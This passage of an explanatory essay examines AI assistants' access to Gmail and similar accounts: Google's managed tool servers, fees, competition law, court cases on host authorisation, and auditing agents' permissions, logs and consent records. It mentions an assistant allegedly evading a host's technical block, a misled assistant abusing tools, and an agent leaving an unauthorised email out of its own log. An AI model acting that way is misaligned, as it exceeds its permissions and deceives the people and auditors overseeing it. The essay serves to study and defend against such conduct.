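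Some of the other gaps Smith listed might protect Maya. Gmail's server had no tool for filters or settings, and a misled assistant could have abused one. The lack of a tool for downloading attachments is more awkward, because if the plumber had sent the invoice as a PDF, the assistant could have found the email but not opened the bill. In Drive, an agent could create a report but not move it into the right folder or share it.

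Because Google runs the servers, it can change what assistants do without waiting for each provider to update its software. Google presents this as a benefit, and it is one if a tool turns out to be dangerous. But an assistant may also gain a new ability after Maya has connected it, and she would not see a new consent screen if her existing scopes cover that ability.

### The case for a single gate, and the case against

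The best argument for Google's rule is that Google can enforce it without trusting the assistant. Progent and Fides work only if the provider installs them and sends every request through them. A check at Google applies to all registered agents and still works if one of them makes a mistake. If a new attack appears, Google can tighten the limits on one tool for everybody. The host also keeps its own log, which the provider doesn't control.

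Managed servers may also reduce how much mail leaves the account. In its announcement, Google says its tools return "synthesized summaries" instead of the raw data the older interface would return. Google presents this as a way to save money and time, but it could also protect privacy if Maya's assistant received a sender, a date and an amount instead of 40 full messages. The assistant would then depend on Google's summary being right.

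Cost is the easiest complaint for developers to quantify. An app can make 5,000 free requests a day to each Google product. If an assistant made 20 Gmail requests a day for each user, it would reach that limit at 250 users. Google expects more than 99% of developers to stay below the limit, but the rest presumably include the companies whose assistants most people use.

From 1 April 2027, larger users will pay $0.10 to $0.50 per 1,000 requests. At 20 requests a day, one person's use would cost between 6 and 30 cents a month before discounts. Faisal reports that the charge applies only above the free allowance, while Parekh, who draws on Google's pricing guide, reports that a paid app is charged from its first MCP request. Either way, a subscription service could easily cover the fee. It would be harder for a free assistant with millions of users, or for one that reads mail constantly in the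 background. The fee has some benefit, since it discourages needless reading.

I find the objection about competition more serious. Google sets the rules for assistants that compete with Gemini, charges them and decides which tools they get. The Information's *Google Tightens Its Grip on Gmail Data* reported complaints from business customers and developers soon after the announcement. According to Parekh, Joshua McKenty, who runs the security company Polyguard and uses Claude to draft his Gmail replies, fears that Google's agents will get privileges that others lack. Peter Liu, co-founder of the financial platform Compound, has to rebuild his calendar connection and thinks Google wants everyone on MCP so it can limit what agents do.

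Google responds that its own agents, including the Gemini agent it introduced for businesses in October, are subject to the same rules. A spokesperson said the change was meant to protect user data and Google's infrastructure. Both reasons may be true, and the change could still favour Google. The objection would be much weaker if Gemini had to use the same tools, ask for the same confirmations and meet the same retention limits. But the differences in training and deletion described above suggest that the same rules do not yet cover everything Google does with a connected mailbox.

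Users could in theory move their mail elsewhere. Guido Appenzeller, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that his firm might have to leave Gmail because of the change. Leaving is a realistic option for a company with its own engineers, but much less so for Maya, who would have to give a new address to everyone who has the old one. *Deploying agents safely in your enterprise* (Thota and Calder, 2026) puts Workspace's reach at 4 billion users and 13 million organisations, so Google's terms could become the normal terms for mail assistants.

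### When the user agrees and the host objects

American courts have not accepted, as a general rule, that an account holder's permission is enough, though Maya might reasonably think it should be, since the mail is hers. The leading case concerns Power Ventures, a company whose website showed a person's social-network accounts in one place. Facebook users gave it access to their accounts, and in 2008 it used that access to promote itself to their friends. Facebook sent the company a letter telling it to stop and blocked its internet address. Power switched to other addresses and continued.

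In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that users' permission was arguably enough to authorize Power's access until Facebook told it to stop. After that, Power was acting "without authorization" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The court compared Power to someone who has a friend's key to a safe deposit box but arrives at the bank carrying a shotgun. The bank can turn him away even though his friend still wants him to open the box.

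The court also held that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate this law. A provider that ignored Google's addendum might therefore breach its contract without being guilty of hacking. Its position would be much worse if it found another way in after Google had told it to stop and blocked it.

*Amazon v. Perplexity* tests the same principle on an AI assistant. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account. Amazon sued in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity had disguised the assistant as an ordinary browser and evaded a technical block. Perplexity argued that a user's agent should have the same permissions as the user.

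On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts with customers' permission but without Amazon's. The Ninth Circuit put her order on hold later that month. Both decisions were preliminary, so neither settled whether a customer can authorise an assistant that the host has refused.

Courts rarely face this question over an assistant connected through OAuth, because the host can cancel its tokens. The law matters more for assistants that sign in through a browser, but hosts have begun to block those too. Parekh reports that Amazon blocked Meta's assistant, Muse, from its store in September, while the shopping platform Shopify allowed it, and that large banks began locking agents out of customer accounts in October.

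Hosts need some power to refuse access. Maya can accept risks to her own mail, but not to Google's servers or their other users, and she can't investigate a provider as Google can. The safe deposit box is a good comparison when the bank turns away a visitor with a shotgun, but less helpful when it turns away everyone except its own employees. *Power Ventures* gives no clear way to distinguish the two cases, because the decision depended on whether Facebook had withdrawn permission, not on how good its reasons were.

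### What the Digital Markets Act requires of hosts

The EU's Digital Markets Act imposes duties on "gatekeepers", very large platforms, for the particular services that the European Commission designates. Under Article 6(9), a gatekeeper must give users, and any third party they authorise, free, continuous and real-time access to the data those users provide or generate on such a service. An assistant that reads mail at its user's request needs almost exactly this kind of access, and a charge per request would be hard to reconcile with the requirement that it be free.

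But the Commission left Gmail out when it designated Google's services in September 2023. Gmail had enough users to meet the numerical thresholds, but the Commission accepted that it was not an important gateway between businesses and their customers. It reached the same conclusion about Microsoft's Outlook.com. Under that designation, the portability duty covers services such as Google Search and YouTube but not Maya's mailbox. Assistants may have weakened the Commission's reasoning, because a mailbox is now a way to reach customers with an AI product.

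Designating Gmail would solve only part of the problem, because portability concerns access to data. It would help an assistant read the invoice but would not oblige Google to let the assistant send the reply. Maya's separate right to portability under Article 20 of the GDPR is weaker still. She can ask for the data she provided, and have it sent directly to another company where that is technically feasible. This is more useful for changing services than for having an assistant check today's mail.

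The interoperability duty in Article 6(7) is more relevant to the complaint about favoured treatment. It requires a gatekeeper to give competitors free access to the same features of a designated operating system or virtual assistant that its own services use. The gatekeeper may take strictly necessary and proportionate measures to protect the system's integrity. In January 2026, the Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google should apply this duty to the Android features that Gemini uses. The proceedings could help a rival assistant on Maya's phone, but they do not cover the servers that hold her email.

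A similar duty for mail would suit assistants better than an unlimited right of access. Google could still require confirmation before any assistant sent an email, as long as the same rule applied to Gemini. It could also block an unsafe provider if it gave reasons that a regulator could review. It would find it harder to justify a tool that only its partners could use, or a 30-day limit on memory that applied to every assistant except its own.

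## Auditing what was granted, used and disclosed

Under Google's addendum, a provider may use Maya's mail only for active tasks and must delete it when she disconnects. Anyone who wants to check this needs records of what the assistant could do in her account, what it did, and whether she authorised it.

The plaintiffs in *Thele v. Google* knew what Gemini could access but not what it had opened. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) makes the same distinction for auditors, who need a record of the run to establish what an agent did because its configuration can show only what it could do.

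| Question | Records that help to answer it | Who holds them if Maya uses an outside assistant |
|---|---|---|
| What could it do? | The scopes she granted, and the tools and approval settings in force at the time | Google has the scopes. The provider has the tools and settings |
| What did it do? | Requests for mail, messages sent, and later uses of the mail | Both companies can record the requests and messages. Only the provider can record later uses |
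| Did she authorise it? | Her request, the grant, any approval, and what the screen showed her | Google has the grant. The provider has her request and usually the approval |

### What account holders and administrators can see

Maya can roughly answer the first question. Her Google account's connections page lists the apps that have access and the products each one can reach. *How To Prevent Third-Party Access To Your Microsoft Account* describes a similar list for personal Microsoft accounts. These lists show permissions, not which emails an app opened. Microsoft's privacy dashboard shows personal users data such as their search, browsing and location history, but it has no separate category for mail that an outside app has read.

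| Who is looking | Connected apps | Record of activity | Does an entry identify the agent as well as the user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, personal account | Yes | No list of emails that outside apps opened | There are no such entries |
| Google, company administrator | Yes, with scopes | API calls in some editions, and a Gmail log | It can name the app. Details of the individual agent are limited to newer Workspace Studio flows |
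| Microsoft, personal account | Yes | No list of emails that outside apps opened | There are no such entries |
| Microsoft, company administrator | Yes, with scopes | Mailbox, Graph, sign-in and Copilot logs | Yes, if the agent has its own Microsoft identity |

Google's *OAuth log events* describes an administrator's log that includes the method an app called and the size of the response. The size is useful because an assistant that receives 50 megabytes of mail to find one invoice has probably read too much. Another field shows whether the user approved an agent's action, but its value is either "True" or blank, so an auditor can't tell whether a blank means the action needed no approval or the approval went unrecorded.

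Google's *Gmail log events* adds fields for the subject, the recipient and the app that acted. *Updates to Gmail log events* (2025) announced that the log would also record when Gemini opens a message for a user. Google provides these entries to company administrators, so Maya can't use them to check what Gemini read in her personal account.

Google identifies individual agents best in Workspace Studio, where company users build automated routines called flows. Google's *New enterprise security controls for Workspace Studio enable expanded collaboration use cases* (2026) announced in August that new flows would have their own identifiers. Quinney (2026) writes in *Defend against agentic risks with multi-layered protections in Google Workspace Studio* that the logs record both the flow and the user whose authority it used. Each flow also gets only the scopes its steps need. A flow that only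 sends email can't open Drive, but if compromised it could still reach the user's Gmail.

Microsoft's records are more detailed but spread across separate logs. In *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, Graeber had an agent email "Here is your invoice" to an outside address on behalf of a user. The mailbox log recorded the user, the agent's ID number, the recipient and the subject. Graeber needed a second log for the scopes and the true IP address, and a third for the agent's name. He then had to infer from two fields that the agent was acting for the user.

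Those logs also showed that the agent had more permissions than it needed. Sending the email required only `Mail.Send`, but the token also let the agent read and change mail and alter mailbox settings. The log entries did not include the user's request, so an auditor could not tell from them whether the user had wanted the email sent.

Microsoft records which files and emails its own Copilot assistants open, the type of access and any prompt injection it detects. The audit log identifies the user's messages but doesn't include their text. Companies pay extra for records of their employees' use of non-Microsoft assistants.

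### A usable record of Maya's reply

*Delegation Rights* (2026) argues that users should have logs of what an agent did, when it acted, under what authorisation and whether the action needed confirmation. For Maya's errand, a useful record could look like this:

| Field | Example entry | What its absence would hide |
|---|---|---|
| Request | "Find the plumber's invoice and reply that I'll pay on Friday" | Whether the assistant had any reason to open a particular email |
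| Version of the permission | Grant 731, version 2: `gmail.readonly` and `gmail.send` | Whether the action was allowed at the time or only after a later change |
| Items read | One search, and one message opened in thread 5821 | Whether the assistant also opened 199 other emails |
| Action | One reply in thread 5821, with a hash of its text | Whether the assistant replied, forwarded something or changed the wording |
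| Recipient | office@plumber.example, no copies | Whether a stranger received the message too |
| Approval | Maya approved this recipient and text at 10:15 on 2 December 2026 | Whether she decided, software decided for her, or she saw a different message |
| Outcome | Gmail accepted one message, with its message ID | Whether the reply failed, or a retry sent it twice |

The record should also identify the agents involved, in case the assistant passed the search to another agent. *SARC* (2026) requires each entry to identify who requested the action, which agent planned it and which carried it out, the tool used, the authority for the action and the rules checked.

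Draft standards don't yet require all of this. AIMS, the IETF working group's successor to the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, lists minimum fields for an audit log. Zhao points out that these fields include the requested action but not details such as its recipient. A log could meet that minimum by recording the action as "sent a reply", without showing whether the reply went to the plumber or a stranger.

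*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) adds that a reviewer should be able to judge each access without consulting the live system. The record therefore needs its own copy of the permission, because if Maya disconnects the assistant tomorrow, Google's list of current permissions will no longer show what the assistant could do today.

### Why one company's log is not enough

Zhao gives the example of an invented firm that claims "a person approves every external email" its agent sends. To make the claim checkable, the auditor first specifies the policy and its version, the emails and period covered, the records required and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The example policy covers emails with attachments and requires a person to approve a grant naming the recipient and the attachment's hash before the agent sends each one.

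The agent, the authorization server and the mail gateway each keep a log. For one email, the agent's chat window recorded a confirmation, but the authorization server's complete log contains no matching grant, which is enough to disprove the claim. For another email, the firm lost the authorization server's log for the relevant hour while moving storage. The auditor can't decide whether that email broke the policy, and should report which record is missing.

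In a third case, the agent's signed log lists three emails, but the gateway delivered four from the same account. The signatures are still valid because they protect only the entries in the log. The auditor can't assume that the agent sent the fourth email, since a person may have used the account.

Zhao proves more generally that an auditor who reads only an agent's own log cannot reliably confirm that every email had permission. Suppose the agent sent an extra email in March without permission and left it out of its log. The log would look the same as if the agent had never sent that email. Confirmation requires an independent record that would reveal the extra email.

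An experiment that Zhao cites supports this. It tested a hash chain, which links log entries so that later changes can be detected, on a log written by the agent's own software. The chain detected none of the 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside that software revealed all of them.

Google could keep this second record for Maya. If her assistant's provider listed one opened email and Google listed 200, she would have good reason to question the provider. But both companies would have to give her records that she, or someone acting for her, could compare.

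### Consent receipts and proof of consent

Article 7(1) of the GDPR requires controllers to be able to demonstrate consent, and the EDPB lets them decide how. It suggests that an online service keep information about the session in which the person consented and the consent process in use at the time, along with a copy of what the person saw. Showing that the website was correctly configured isn't enough. The EDPB also warns against collecting excessive data just to prove consent.

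ISO/IEC TS 27560, an international technical specification from 2023, gives these records a common structure. The controller keeps a consent record and can give the person a consent receipt. Maya's receipt might identify the provider, the version of its privacy notice, the purposes, the types of data, the retention period and how to withdraw. It could also show when she consented and whether that consent was still in force.

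With such a receipt, Maya could show that her consent in March did not cover a daily inbox summary the provider added later. The log of granted permissions in Graeber's test would help her less, because it records the account, the time, the app and a permission called `access_agent`, but not what the agent was for.

A recorded click shows that someone using Maya's account pressed a button, but not that she read the notice or understood that "read email" included her clinic's letters. The AIMS draft likewise states that confirmations in an agent's interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization".

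The click also can't prove that the provider used the data properly, because it comes before the use. A provider could keep a perfect receipt for Maya's consent to mail search and then train a model on the results. An auditor would have to compare the purposes on the receipt with records of what the provider did. A shared identifier in both would make the comparison easier.

### How to measure excess authority

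*SkillScope* (2026) treats an action as over-privileged if it falls outside the authority that the user's request conveys or isn't necessary for the task. The same action can therefore be appropriate for one request and excessive for another. Applied to standing access, two simple measures for a single request are:

```text
unused permissions = permissions granted but not used / permissions granted
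excess items       = items reachable but not needed / items reachable
```

Maya's assistant has 24 Gmail tools and uses three for the reply, so 21 (87.5%) are unused. Counted by scope, the unused share is 0% if she has granted `gmail.readonly` and `gmail.send`, because the assistant uses both. It would also be 0% with `gmail.modify` alone, although that scope allows more. An auditor comparing products should therefore use the same unit for all of them, preferably the smallest operation that the host can control separately.

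The second, simpler measure is the share of the assistant's access that the task doesn't need. If the task needs one email and the assistant can access 40,000, the excess is 39,999 of 40,000, or 99.9975%. This measures access, so it stays the same whether the assistant opens one email or 200. A separate count of opened emails would show that 199 of the 200, or 99.5%, were unnecessary.

An auditor would need three more measures to judge whether the permissions suited the task:

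- **Forbidden effects still possible.** The auditor lists actions that Maya would refuse and tries them in a test account. With her two scopes, sending a bank letter to a stranger would work, but deleting mail would fail.
- **Permitted work refused.** This is the share of legitimate requests that the controls wrongly block.
- **Prompts per task.** Maya's errand needs one if the assistant asks only before sending.

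An assistant with no access would score perfectly on the first measure but be useless, which the second would show. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* also proposes measuring delay, compatibility with existing identity systems and whether the controls preserve audit records. It notes that researchers have not agreed on a standard set of measures.

Excess permissions are common in other software too. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis in which the people and programs with cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions. They also cite a study that found excess permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub.

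A test that counts only bad actions can miss excess authority. Suppose two assistants each answer 1,000 invoices correctly, but one can only reply in the relevant thread while the other could also empty the mailbox. Both get a perfect score. Zhou and Zhang therefore want tests to examine unused permissions and the unauthorised effects that remain possible. Attack benchmarks such as AgentDojo help, but they reveal only the excess authority that their attacks try to use.

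*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) improves on counting only completed bad actions by also recording blocked attempts. This can expose an agent that repeatedly tries to exceed its task but is stopped by a good barrier. But the score still depends on what the agent attempts, so permission to delete Maya's mail would not affect it if the agent never tried to delete any.

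### What makes these audits difficult

A detailed log of Maya's requests, correspondents and subject lines would reveal much of her private life. In some companies, administrators can also read the content of employees' messages during an investigation. Zhao recommends keeping only the fields needed to reach a verdict, and limiting who can access them and how long they are kept. For example, the log could store a hash of Maya's reply instead of a second copy of the text, and someone who had the original could still check that it matched.

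Deleting logs sooner reduces the privacy risk but destroys evidence. Topedia's *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview* reports that Microsoft keeps audit data for up to 180 days, or 365 with a higher-level licence. Under the 180-day limit, an investigator in December could not check what an assistant had opened in March.

Companies also write the logs for their own products, and outsiders have found gaps. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Datadog Security Labs, 2026) reports that Microsoft's tool for building agents failed to log certain administrative actions in August and September 2025. Microsoft fixed the problem by 5 October, but logging for two of the four affected event types later became unreliable again and was still unreliable in March 2026. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Redmond, 2025) describes another fault, which Microsoft corrected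 after someone reported it, in which some audit records lacked details of the files Copilot had used.

Mail is even harder to trace after it reaches the provider. Google can record that it released the plumber's invoice, but not whether the provider then put part of it in a web search or used it for training. An auditor could put an invented phrase in a test email and look for it elsewhere. Finding it would be good evidence of a leak, but not finding it would prove little.

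### Independent audits and certificates

The independent certification that exists mostly examines a company's processes. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an outside auditor can certify that an organisation has a system for managing AI risks. Neither that certificate nor Google's security assessments of outside apps show how many emails an assistant opens.

AIUC-1, a standard launched in 2025 by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, is more specific to agents. It combines an outside audit with technical testing, and it requires, among other things, that agents' access be limited to task-relevant data and that their activity be logged. This is closer to what Maya needs, but the scheme mainly serves companies that sell agents to businesses. A certificate alone also doesn't give her a measure of how much unnecessary access her assistant has, or a record of what it did with her mail.

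The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to allow automatic event logging from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on their type. An ordinary mail assistant probably won't count as high-risk. Zhao notes that the Act doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim, and that two standards on AI logging were still awaiting final approval in September 2026.

Zhao's method could be a starting point for a more useful audit, though nobody has tested it on a working agent. An auditor could apply it to a narrow claim, such as "this version opened no email outside the user's requests during November". The certificate would have to identify the version and its tools, because a later update could change what the assistant does with the same Gmail permission.
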